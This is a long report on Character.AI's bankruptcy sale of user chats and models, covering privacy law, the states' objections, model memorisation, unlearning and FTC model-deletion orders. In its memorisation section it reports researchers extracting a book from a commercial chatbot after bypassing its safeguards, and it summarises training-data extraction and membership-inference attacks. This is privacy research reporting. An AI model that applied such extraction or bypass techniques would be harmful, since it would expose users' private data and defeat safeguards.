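The reply is much less reassuring about targeted ads on Character.AI, because advertising is part of running the platform. The buyer could keep the service open and sort users by illness or debt without ever selling a conversation. Some use of chats for advertising is probably the most likely of the three risks, since ads already bring in almost half of the revenue and the privacy policy appears to allow tailored ads. The harm would depend on what the owner inferred and who received it. Few people would mind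 seeing an ad for a fantasy game because they chat with dragon characters. Dana would have much more reason to object if the owner used her depression to choose ads, and more still if it sent an ad network a label marking her as depressed.

The threat of lawsuits might discourage the more intrusive uses. A California privacy law on intercepted communications allows damages of $5,000 per violation, Batt notes, so 10,000 successful claims would cost $50 million, more than the winning bid. But plaintiffs have had mixed results applying that law to ad trackers. Batt also thinks a company could overcome all the claims in the Perplexity case by getting informed consent, though a click on a generic privacy policy might not be enough. A new owner could try to get that consent with a clear request the next time users log in.

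Later resale is harder to judge. The buyer's backer, Octave Advisors, is an investment firm, and such firms often buy businesses to sell them later. If Character.AI keeps losing money, its owner might have to sell quickly, and the data could attract buyers who have no interest in running the app. Rijo reports that the November contract set no privacy or safety rules for the buyer after closing, so any limits would have to come from the court's order or general law. The assurances of 2 December cover only what Smirks and Pangs intends to do, and a later owner could have other plans for the chats.

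## What binds a buyer of personal data in bankruptcy

The Bankruptcy Code, the judge's order, or the privacy laws that apply to any company could limit what Smirks and Pangs does with the chats. The Code provides the weakest limits because its one rule about customers' personal data mainly holds a company to its own privacy policy, and Character.AI's policy appears to allow a transfer.

### How sections 363(b)(1) and 332 work

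Congress added the rule to section 363(b)(1) in 2005. Judge Brian Walsh quotes and interprets it in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *23andMe Holding Co* (2025), the opinion that approved the sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. A judge applying the rule has up to three questions to answer:

1. On the day the bankruptcy began, did the company have a privacy policy that prohibited transferring personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties? If not, the rule doesn't apply, and the sale needs only the approval that any section 363 sale needs.
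2. If it had such a policy, is the sale consistent with it? A consistent sale satisfies the rule.
3. If the sale is inconsistent, has anyone shown that it would violate other laws? The judge can approve it if nobody has, but only after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman and a hearing on the circumstances of the sale.

A judge can therefore approve a sale that breaks a privacy promise. The third question also favours the seller, because the judge only has to find that no objector has shown the sale to be unlawful.

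The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information covers details that people give a company to get a product or service, such as a name or email address. It also covers other information about an identified person that would let someone contact or identify them. Chat logs attached to an account almost certainly qualify. Logs without names or account details might not, even if a determined reader could work out who wrote them.

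Under Section 332, the court orders the US Trustee to appoint a disinterested person as ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. The ombudsman advises the judge on how much privacy consumers could lose or gain and on alternatives that would reduce the losses, but cannot block a sale. Seven days would be very little time to study a company like Character.AI. The ombudsman in the 23andMe case had about six weeks.

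Walsh made two rulings that bear on Character.AI. The 23andMe ombudsman had argued that the relevant policy could depend on when a customer signed up and should include privacy promises made elsewhere on the website. Walsh decided that only the formal policy in force on the filing date counts. He thought it implausible that Congress wanted courts to study years of old policies to decide whether to appoint an ombudsman. He accepted that a company could exploit this by loosening its policy shortly before filing.

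Walsh also ruled that a permissive policy does not excuse a company from other laws. 23andMe and its buyer had argued that state restrictions no longer applied once a sale matched the policy. Walsh replied that, under that argument, a company could sell its customers' video-viewing histories despite a state ban if its published policy was loose enough. On his reading, a last-minute policy change might let a company avoid having an ombudsman appointed, but it would not exempt the sale from other laws. Judge Shannon, in Delaware, doesn't have to follow a Missouri bankruptcy court, but few other opinions examine the rule so closely.

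### Character.AI's policy

Character.AI argued on 27 October that the law did not require an ombudsman because the policy in force when it filed permits the sale and transfer of user data. The anoni.net article partly supports this reading of the policy. Under the version it examined, dated 27 August 2025, the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a merger, sale of assets or acquisition. The clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy* has the same wording and also covers negotiations before a deal. But users could hardly tell from "certain information" that a new owner could receive a year of their conversations. 23andMe's policy stated much more clearly that personal data might be "accessed, sold or transferred" in a bankruptcy and that the policy would still apply to the buyer.

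The US Trustee called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous", as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. In the filing, the Trustee acknowledges that the policy permits a transfer if the company is sold, but also quotes a chatbot's promise not to share anything "unless you give the okay". The company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The Trustee asked the company to document the earlier versions, whether they mentioned transfers in a sale, and how it told users about changes.

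According to Constantin, the attorneys general point to a different sentence in the policy, which read, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Smirks and Pangs has bid $24.7 million in cash for a business whose assets include that information.

An ordinary user could reasonably have taken that sentence as a promise that nobody would buy their chats. Under section 363(b)(1), though, the company probably has the better argument. 23andMe's older policies also contained both a promise not to sell personal information without consent and a clause about selling the business, and Walsh said he would have read even those versions as authorising the sale. The July update may matter less than its timing suggests, since the August 2025 version already had a clause on business transfers. The chatbots' promises would not be part of the formal policy, but they may support a claim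 of deception.

### How Lucy Thomson became ombudsman

On 14 October, two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia reserved the right to request a privacy ombudsman. The US Trustee asked for one in an objection on 27 October. Two days later the states adopted that objection in full, as Rijo (2026) reports in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*. They added that the company's motion did not make "readily apparent" that the company wanted to sell the whole platform.

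Character.AI replied that it did not have enough cash for a much longer process, but that it would consent to the appointment of an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances". At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Shannon did not require an ombudsman but strongly encouraged the company to consider one, according to the legal news service MLex.

By 18 November the judge had ordered an appointment, and the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson (spelled "Thompson" in the press release cited here), a data privacy expert. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice, credits pressure from the states for the appointment. The judge's encouragement and the company's willingness to negotiate probably helped too. Thomson's remit covers any sale involving user accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets, so she can consider the models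 as well as the chat logs.

Appointing an ombudsman doesn't mean that the judge thinks the privacy policy prohibits the sale. In the 23andMe case, the parties agreed to an ombudsman, and Judge Walsh later concluded that the law may not have required one.

North Carolina's attorney general said in a press release that Thomson is due to file reports on privacy problems and possible protections before any assets are sold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Coverage up to early December describes no report from her. Even a critical report might not stop the sale. In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman could not conclude that the sale complied with either the company's privacy policies or state law. He recommended getting separate consent from every customer, but Walsh approved the sale without it.

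### What the states asked for

In their October notice, the states set nine conditions for anyone who bought the app or its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, describes four of them:

- The buyer must check users' ages effectively.
- It must remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers.
- It must not train models on chats beyond what users have consented to.
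- When users opt out of advertising uses of their data, the choice must apply to the whole account and not just to one device.

On 5 November the company filed a template contract for bidders that contained none of these nine conditions, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Under the template, investigations by attorneys general would not count as a "material adverse effect", the contract's standard for a serious problem with what the buyer is getting.

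Constantin reports that after Smirks and Pangs signed, the states objected that it would be free to ignore Character.AI's privacy policy and refuse users' deletion requests. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) makes the same point about deletion on behalf of Oregon's attorney general.

This criticism of the contract is fair, but it overstates the buyer's freedom. About 20 states, including Oregon, have a general privacy law that gives residents a right to have many companies delete their data, and a bankruptcy sale does not cancel that right. The criticism is stronger in the other states, where many users would depend on the company's own policy.

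According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, the company assured the states in writing in October that it shares no chat content for advertising and that British and EU users can refuse to let their data train its models. But a company can use chats for its own ads without sharing them, and the training opt-out doesn't cover Americans.

### The signed contract

According to Rijo, the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November makes the sale depend on a court order that lets chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". If the judge grants the order, users who do nothing will have their chats transferred.

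Users can avoid this by deleting their accounts now, before the sale closes, according to *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026). About 1.9 million 23andMe customers, roughly one in eight, deleted theirs between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing. But people who left Character.AI years ago may have forgotten they had an account.

The order must also find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. For example, the parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot in 2025 could seek money from the bankrupt company but not from the new owner. Buyers in bankruptcy often get this kind of protection. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that the buyer of the airline TWA was not liable for employees' discrimination claims against TWA.

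The protection has limits. In 2016 another appeals court held that General Motors' bankruptcy sale could not block certain claims by car owners who had not received proper notice. The finding would also be a poor defence for how the buyer later used old chats. For example, using the fictional Dana's 2025 conversations to target ads at her in 2027 would be new conduct.

The third term concerns representations, the seller's statements of fact to the buyer. Character.AI made several about users' privacy consents, age checks, minors and its dealings with attorneys general. They expire when the sale closes, so the buyer would have little recourse under the contract if it learned in January that the company had lacked consent for some of the data. Representations commonly expire at closing in bankruptcy sales because the seller usually pays its money out to creditors and then shuts down.

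Character.AI made these statements to the buyer, so users probably could not have enforced them even before they expired. For users, the expiry matters less than the lack of any privacy promises from the buyer in the contract.

The contract also requires that the order impose no obligations on the buyer without its agreement. Judge Shannon could still insist on privacy conditions, but Smirks and Pangs could then refuse to close. A threat to do so would be less powerful because Immersive Holdings would be next in line. The company, the buyer, the states and Thomson will probably negotiate over the conditions.

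The only change to the treatment of user data that the company has announced since November is the exclusion of minors' accounts. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* does not mention the terms on consent, liability or representations, so there is no sign that the auction changed them. If it did, objectors can challenge the changes at the sale hearing under the rules in the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*.

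### The exclusion of minors' accounts

The company's promise not to transfer under-18 accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but it does not protect children whom the company has recorded as adults, a problem the states raised in October. It may also fail to protect users who have since turned 18. The promise covers "under-18 users", which ordinarily means people who are under 18 now. On that reading, someone who joined at 16 in early 2023 is now an adult, and their account would transfer along with everything they wrote at 16. The company could fix this by using each user's date of birth to exclude messages they wrote before turning 18.

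The statement does not cover what will happen to the excluded data, which will stay with a bankrupt company that has sold its business and has few staff to look after the data. Deleting it would be safest for most of the children. But some families have sued over harm to their children, so the company may have to preserve some chats as evidence. The judge could order the company to delete the rest by a fixed date.

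### Toysmart, RadioShack and 23andMe

The 2005 rule exists because of Toysmart, an online toy shop. Toysmart had told customers that it would never share their personal information with a third party, but when it failed in 2000, it advertised its customer list for sale. The FTC sued, and also alleged that Toysmart had collected children's details through a trivia contest without their parents' consent.

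The FTC agreed to a settlement that would have let Toysmart sell the list only with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that would follow the original privacy policy. Many states opposed any sale, and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve the settlement before a buyer had come forward. In 2001 a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed before any outside buyer received it.

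RadioShack, an electronics chain, went bankrupt in Delaware in 2015 with records on about 117 million customers. It had promised in its privacy policy not to sell personal information, and on signs in its shops not to sell its mailing list. Texas led a coalition of states that objected to the sale of the records.

The buyer, General Wireless, paid $26.2 million for the brand and a much smaller set of data. It got email addresses only for customers active in the previous two years, and no phone numbers or payment card details. Customers could opt out, and General Wireless had to follow RadioShack's existing privacy policy. Judge Brendan Shannon approved these terms.

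23andMe's 2025 sale is the most similar case to Character.AI's because 23andMe's privacy policy allowed a transfer and the buyer planned to keep the service running. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, paid $305 million for the business, including the genetic data of about 13 million customers. It agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and always let customers delete their data or opt out of research. It also accepted limits on future sales and promised not to share personal information with insurers. Five states still objected because their genetic privacy laws generally require consent before a company transfers or discloses genetic data.

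The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale partly because little would change for customers, who would deal with the same staff under a slightly stronger privacy policy. Walsh thought that requiring everyone's consent would probably have backfired. The parties' fallback was for TTAM to take over the company itself through a reorganisation plan. The consent laws would not have applied, because the data would never have left the company. This plan would have cost an estimated $20 million and left out the extra privacy protections.

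Character.AI's sale looks weaker on these points. Most of the company's staff have gone to Disney, the buyer is an investment firm's new company, and the November contract contained no privacy commitments like TTAM's. But chat logs are not covered by any close equivalent of the genetic privacy laws, so the states have less specific law to rely on.

In all three cases, the data was either transferred with privacy conditions or not transferred. These were famous cases that attracted regulators, so they are weak evidence of how courts treat an ordinary company's customer list. Christopher Bradley, a legal scholar whom Walsh cites, titled his 2023 article on the subject *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts*. But Character.AI's case has attracted regulators too, and Judge Shannon has approved a negotiated compromise before. He seems more likely to approve the sale with added conditions than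 to block it or approve the November terms unchanged.

### Laws that apply after closing

Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that the existing privacy policy would bind the buyer unless users consented to a change, perhaps in return for an incentive. The FTC similarly considers it deceptive or unfair for a company to collect data under one set of promises and then apply materially different terms to it without people's clear consent. It brought a case on this basis against the education company Gateway Learning in 2004.

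This conflicts with the states' claim that the buyer would not have to follow the policy. Both can be partly right, because the contract doesn't impose the policy, but the buyer would risk an FTC case by ignoring it. However, the old policy offers little protection against advertising, because it appears to allow tailored ads already.

State laws add further restrictions. California does not count the transfer of data with a business in bankruptcy as a sale, so Californians can't stop it by opting out of sales. They can opt out if the new owner later sells their data, and the new owner must notify them before using the data in ways materially inconsistent with earlier promises. Maryland bans selling sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation. Washington requires separate consent to sell health data and lets individuals sue. The federal children's privacy law covers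 only children under 13, and HIPAA, the main medical privacy law, does not generally cover companion apps.

A user's protection will therefore depend heavily on where they live. Ohio has no general privacy law that would make the new owner delete Dana's chats if she told it to. Enforcement is also slow. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and an agency may not learn that a company has misused chats until long after the data has spread.

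Conditions in the sale order would be easier to enforce because the court could punish a breach as contempt. They could apply in every state and cover uses that the old policy allows, such as targeting ads with health information from chats. They would also need to bind later owners, because a buyer can also go bankrupt. General Wireless, which bought RadioShack's customer data in 2015, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017.

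## How chats become part of a model and how hard they are to remove

Even with strict conditions on the chat logs, any model that Character.AI trained on users' chats would keep what it had learned from them. How much of a conversation a model retains, and whether anyone can remove it, depends on how the company trained the model.

### From a chat log to a training set

A character can recall last week's conversation even if the model was never trained on it. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) explains that the model predicts each reply from the character's description and the chat history. The app supplies that history with every new message, and the model weights don't change. If Dana, the fictional pharmacist, deleted the chat, her therapist character would have nothing to recall.

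Training happens separately, on copies of many chats at once. The company chooses which conversations to use, then filters out spam, duplicates and some personal information. OpenAI, for example, takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Filters can still miss a phrase that would identify Dana.

The filtered copy is a separate file from the chat log, so if Dana deletes her account, the company also has to find her messages in the training set. This is harder if it has already removed her name and user ID to protect her privacy. Jones reports that Character.AI's training datasets are also among the assets on offer.

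The company can then train a model on the chats in two main ways. In fine-tuning, it trains an existing model further on example conversations, so the model gets better at predicting similar replies. In learning from ratings, the model produces several replies, people judge them, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, says it uses human reviewers for this. Character.AI's users can do some of this work unpaid when they rate a reply or swipe to get a different one.

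The training method affects privacy. Developers often fine-tune a model to predict only the chatbot's side of a conversation, with the user's messages as context. Dana's own words would then affect the model less directly, although therapist characters tend to repeat what people tell them. Training on a rating teaches the model which reply she liked and may teach it little else about her.

### How a sentence changes model weights

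Most training uses some version of this rule:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The gradient measures how much the model's error would grow if the weight increased slightly. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

A very simple model might have a single weight, w, which controls how likely it is that "sertraline" comes after "I keep forgetting to take my". The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), so a weight of −4.6 gives about 1%. Dana's chat contains the sentence "I keep forgetting to take my sertraline". For this model, the gradient is the probability minus 1, or −0.99. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is −4.6 + 0.099 = −4.501, and the probability rises to 1.1%. After 50 updates on the same sentence, it would be over 40%.

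A real model has billions of weights, all shaped by huge amounts of text, so one sentence usually changes each weight very little. Repetition in that text makes a model likely to reproduce a passage.

Deleting Dana's chat log leaves the weight at −4.501, because the rule uses the text only during the update. The company can't just subtract her 0.099 either, because it calculated every later update from weights that her chat had already changed.

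### What Character.AI has disclosed

According to Jones, Character.AI says in its training disclosure that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data it processes may contain personal information. DeleteMe, which sells data-removal services, reports that Character.AI uses "some of the data" people share and takes steps to remove personal information first. Both accounts can be true, because filters miss some personal information. Character.AI may have published the disclosure because section 3111 of the California Civil Code has required AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. Dana could not learn from such a summary whether her chats were used.

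According to Terms.Law, Character.AI's privacy policy allows training on chats and offers no universal opt-out, and teenagers' data is treated the same way unless a regional law protects it. ConductAtlas lists voice recordings as possible training material too. The training opt-out for British and European users covers only new content, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* If so, a Londoner's opt-out in 2026 would not cover chats they wrote in 2024.

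Several of these summaries are automated or come from companies with something to sell, but they agree on the main point. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) also found that all six US developers it examined trained on users' chats by default. Character.AI therefore very likely trained on some American adults' conversations, though there is no public figure for how many.

Kentucky's Attorney General makes a more serious claim, alleging that the company deceived people by "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model without their consent. A separate count alleges that children told chatbots their names, ages, feelings and health problems, and that the company used these conversations to train its model and earn subscription revenue.

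The company's own disclosure supports the general claim that it trained on chats, but the allegations about consent and children need more evidence. The public complaint's passages on training don't mention a particular model, date or internal document, although other parts of the complaint are redacted because they draw on confidential company records. If Terms.Law is right about teenagers' data, the company probably trained on some minors' chats. That would not prove the claim about children under 13, and the policy says the service is not designed for them.

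### In-house models, open models and provenance records

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, said in its 2025 risk assessment that Character.AI had built its own large language models. Character.AI described one family, Kaiju, in a November 2025 blog post. The Kaiju models came in three sizes, with 13 billion, 34 billion and 110 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight). By then Character.AI was moving to other developers' open-weight models. Rijo reports that the sale covers all of the company's AI models and weights, so the buyer should get both the models Character.AI built itself and those based on open-weight models.

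Whether Character.AI built a model in-house or started from an open-weight one affects how hard it is to remove chats. Chats could have entered an in-house model at any stage of its training, but they could have entered an open-weight model only after Character.AI downloaded it, and the original is usually still available.

Jones reports that the company told its buyer its records identified the sources of each model's training data "in material respects", a qualification that allows for gaps. The records could show which models were trained on chats and under which version of the privacy policy, but they might not show whose chats were used. Someone would need that information to remove children's conversations.

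In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company promises not to transfer under-18 users' data, but does not mention whether it used their chats to train any of the models it is selling.

### How much a model can hold

According to Rijo, the Consumer Federation argues in its letter that chats are built into the models. Anthropic says its own models "do not store text like a database". Both can be right, because a model contains no file of Dana's messages, but its weights may still let it reproduce some of them.

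Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, measured how much language models can memorise. They trained very small models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorised them. The models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per parameter.

If the same limit applies to the smallest Kaiju model, its capacity is 13 billion × 3.6 ≈ 47 billion bits, or nearly 6 gigabytes. Dana's log has about 130,000 tokens. A good model can already predict much of an ordinary sentence, so suppose storing the log exactly takes 3 more bits per token, or 390,000 bits in total. The model could then hold about 120,000 logs of that length if it memorised nothing else. Character.AI has had about 163 million users, so that is less than one log for every thousand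 users.

So the model can't contain most users' conversations word for word, unless they were very short. But the estimate doesn't show which chats it kept, because training does not divide the total capacity equally among users. Private details can also take up very little space. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so one number for each of the 163 million users would fill only 12% of the capacity. A real model would not store numbers this efficiently, but capacity alone can't rule out that it memorised Dana's number.

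The figure is also rough because the calculation applies a result from much smaller models to a 13-billion-parameter one, and because the larger Kaiju models would have more capacity.

### What researchers have extracted

Language models can memorise large parts of famous books. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested more than a dozen models in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, meaning it would continue a passage correctly for 50 tokens at least half the time. It had memorised much less of most other books.

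Ahmed and colleagues (2026) got similar results from commercial chatbots in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They recovered 95.8% of the same book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to bypass safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

These results are a poor guide to the average chat, because Harry Potter appears many times on the web, while most private chats appear once in a training set, if at all. The most repeated text in Character.AI's logs is probably the characters' opening messages, which aren't users' secrets. The users most at risk may be those who paste the same paragraph about themselves into every new chat.

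*Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models* (Barbero et al., 2025) is more relevant because it covers the later stages of training, where companies often use chats. The researchers worked mainly with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. When they gave the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it produced text that closely resembled examples from its fine-tuning. A search for near-identical wording would have missed about nine-tenths of these matches. But the examples were mostly things like maths problems and instructions. A close paraphrase of Dana's chat might not identify Dana, even though a close paraphrase of a maths problem gives away the problem.

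Researchers can also test whether a particular text was in the training data, a method called membership inference. It relies on a model predicting text unusually well if it was trained on that text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) ran a computationally demanding version of this test on models with up to a billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, its score (AUC) stayed below 0.7. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test would identify the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

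A result like that could not prove that the company trained on one of Dana's messages. Proof would be more likely with a year of her chats, or if the company had fine-tuned a model with many passes over a small set of chats.

The federation's claim that chats are "built into" the models is therefore correct if it means that the chats helped to set the models' weights. If it means that the models contain people's conversations, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that they contain fragments of some users' conversations, more often where the text was repeated in the training data.

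### Four ways to take chats out

| Method | What it removes | Cost | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the chats | The direct influence of every excluded chat | High for an in-house model, much lower for one based on open weights | Inspect the new training set and the training records |
| Returning to an earlier version | Everything the model learned after that version, useful or not | Little computing, but worse conversation | Compare the file with the original |
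| Machine unlearning | Some of the chats' influence, often less than it seems | Usually low | Try to recover the material |
| Output filter | Nothing from the weights | Low | Try to get around the filter |

Retraining may be cheaper than it sounds. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens (about 77,000 logs as long as Dana's) would take 7.8 × 10²⁰ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 540 hours, which would cost around $1,400 at $2.50 an hour. Training the same model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would cost about $270,000. Real projects cost several times more because of failed runs and salaries, and Character.AI has few engineers left. Still, the company was recently spending about $7 million a month on compute.

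For models based on open weights, the simplest way to start clean is to download the original model again. It would contain none of the chats stored on Character.AI's servers, and anyone could confirm that the file matched the published one. The company would then have to fine-tune it on conversations it had clear permission to use. It should exclude conversations written by its old models, because these could pass on some of what those models had learned. For an in-house model, the company would need a version saved before it was trained on any chats, and one may not exist.

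Even retraining a model without some of its data can leave privacy risks. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found that new models trained without certain texts could still complete some of them, partly because near-copies remained in the training data. Borkar and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, found that removing some people's details could lead a model to reproduce other people's. If Character.AI retrained without children's chats, it would need to check that the new model had not started revealing adults' personal details.

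Retraining would protect people less if a copy of the old model survived elsewhere, for example with a licensee such as Google. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (Wu et al., 2025) showed that someone who has the models from before and after retraining can compare them to recover the removed text. In some cases, comparing the two doubled the success rate.

Output filters check a model's replies and block the ones they are set to detect. For a filter to detect users' chats, the company would have to keep the chats, or at least some kind of fingerprint of them. A filter also doesn't protect against the model's owner, who can switch it off.

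### Why unlearned material can return

Many machine unlearning methods run training updates in reverse on the unwanted text, which makes the model worse at predicting it. They also train the model on other text so that it keeps its general abilities. This is quick, but much of the information may stay in the weights even if the model stops producing the text.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantising a model can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer digits, which companies often do to make a model cheaper to run. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general abilities, models still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantisation to 4 bits per weight, they had 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights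 so little that rounding cancelled most of the changes.

Further training can have the same effect. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues (2025) took models that had undergone unlearning and fine-tuned them on small amounts of loosely related public text. The models began to reproduce material that the unlearning was meant to remove. A new owner of Character.AI would probably keep fine-tuning its models on people's conversations, so removed chats could return without anyone trying to recover them. Nobody seems to have tested this with companion chats.

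*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) describes a sturdier method, which trains a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the unlearned version. The copy resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing. That saving could matter for a large in-house model. The method probably isn't worthwhile for a model based on open weights, because starting again from the original takes little computing and is much easier to verify.

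### Testing Character.AI's models

No one appears to have published a test of whether Character.AI's models retain users' chats. Outsiders can learn little about this by talking to the characters, which invent personal details all the time. If a character mentioned a pharmacist in Toledo who forgot her sertraline, only someone with the chat logs could tell whether that detail came from a real chat.

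An expert with access to the weights, the training sets and the logs could do much better. They could give a model the first half of some chats from its training set and count how often it completed them correctly. They could also check whether it predicted those chats more accurately than similar ones it had never trained on. Chats from British and European users who opted out would be useful for this comparison because they come from the same period. Chats written after the training ended would be less useful, since a model might predict them less accurately only because they mention newer things. For models based on open weights, the expert could run the same chats through the original model to see what Character.AI's training had added.

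A test like this could prove that a model had retained some chats, but not that it had retained none, because a better attack might detect chats that the first one missed.

The best time to test the models against the children's chats is before the sale closes, while Character.AI has both. Afterwards, the models will belong to Smirks and Pangs, the chats will stay with the bankrupt company, and the test will need both companies' cooperation.

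## Orders to destroy models built on improperly obtained data

Since 2019 the FTC has ordered at least ten companies to destroy models as well as the data behind them. Winters presumably had these orders in mind as precedent. They are weaker precedent than their number suggests, because no company has fought one in court.

### Why the FTC began ordering deletion

Disgorgement is an old remedy in which a court makes a wrongdoer give up the profits of the wrong, even if the victims lost less than the wrongdoer gained. In 2021 Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, applied the idea to data, saying that companies should give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits", meaning the algorithms built from it. If a company deletes data it had no right to use but keeps the model trained on it, it may still have most of what it wanted the data for.

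The FTC had previously let companies keep models trained on improperly obtained data. In 2019 it fined Google $170 million for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but Google kept the algorithms it had trained on that data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented partly for that reason, according to *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a legal study of model deletion orders. He later called model deletion "an important course correction".

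Deleting a model also stops it from doing further harm. A model can reveal its training data, and it can also apply what it learned to people who weren't in that data. For example, a model trained on the chats of people with depression might get better at detecting depression in someone who has never used the app.

The name "algorithmic disgorgement" is slightly misleading. In ordinary disgorgement, the wrongdoer hands over money, some of which may go to the victims, but under these orders the company destroys the model and nobody receives anything.

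### What Everalbum had to destroy

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In February 2017 it added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). The company told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. But the FTC (2021) alleged that face recognition was on automatically, and that only users in the European Union or one of three US states could turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept photos that it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts. The company used Ever photos to train face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses.

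The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company three deadlines:

- Within 30 days, it had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, it had to delete its face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) for every user who had not expressly consented to them by then.
- Also within 90 days, it had to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever users, which included ordinary photos of identifiable people.

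The duty to delete models was by far the broadest. If a user gave consent during the 90 days, Everalbum could keep that person's face embedding, but the definition of models had no exception for consent. Everalbum would have had to delete a model even if only one of the millions of photos used to train it came from Ever.

Everalbum had to send the FTC written statements, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted everything. The FTC could demand records and interview staff, but the order did not require an outside expert to inspect the company's servers. Everalbum could keep material the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why.

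Before training face recognition on users' photos again, Everalbum had to explain the purpose separately from its privacy policy and get express consent. The order also covered the company's successors and required Everalbum to notify the FTC within 14 days of filing for bankruptcy. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine.

The order may have done Everalbum little harm by the time it took effect. The company had closed the Ever app in August 2020 and said that the face recognition model it released the next month used no Ever users' data. It still had to destroy its older models, but it already had a replacement to sell. The FTC's investigation may have been one reason it built the replacement, so the threat of deletion could have had an effect before the order did. According to the law firm Weil, the company also settled a class action in February 2021 over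 its use of the photos.

### The other orders

The case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo is the closest to the concerns about Character.AI's younger users. The companies ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, and the government alleged that they collected the children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department. They also had 90 days to destroy any model developed even partly with personal information collected from children through Kurbo. The FTC (2022) let them keep the underlying data if parents gave consent afterwards.

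| Company | Data | Alleged wrong | Models to destroy | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Facebook profiles | Told users it did not collect identifiable information | Any algorithms or equations that came even partly from the data | No, but the company did not contest the case |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos | Misled users about face recognition and deletion | Any built even partly with users' biometric information | Yes |
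| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Children's personal data | Lacked proper parental consent | Any built even partly with the children's data | Yes |
| Ring (2023) | Home security videos | Let staff view private videos and trained algorithms on them without consent | Any developed by reviewing and labelling the videos, unless deletion was technically infeasible | Yes |
| Edmodo (2023) | Pupils' personal data | Lacked proper parental consent and used the data for ads | Any built even partly with the data | Yes |
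| Rite Aid (2023) | Shoppers' photos and videos | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged people as criminals | Any derived even partly from the images | Yes |
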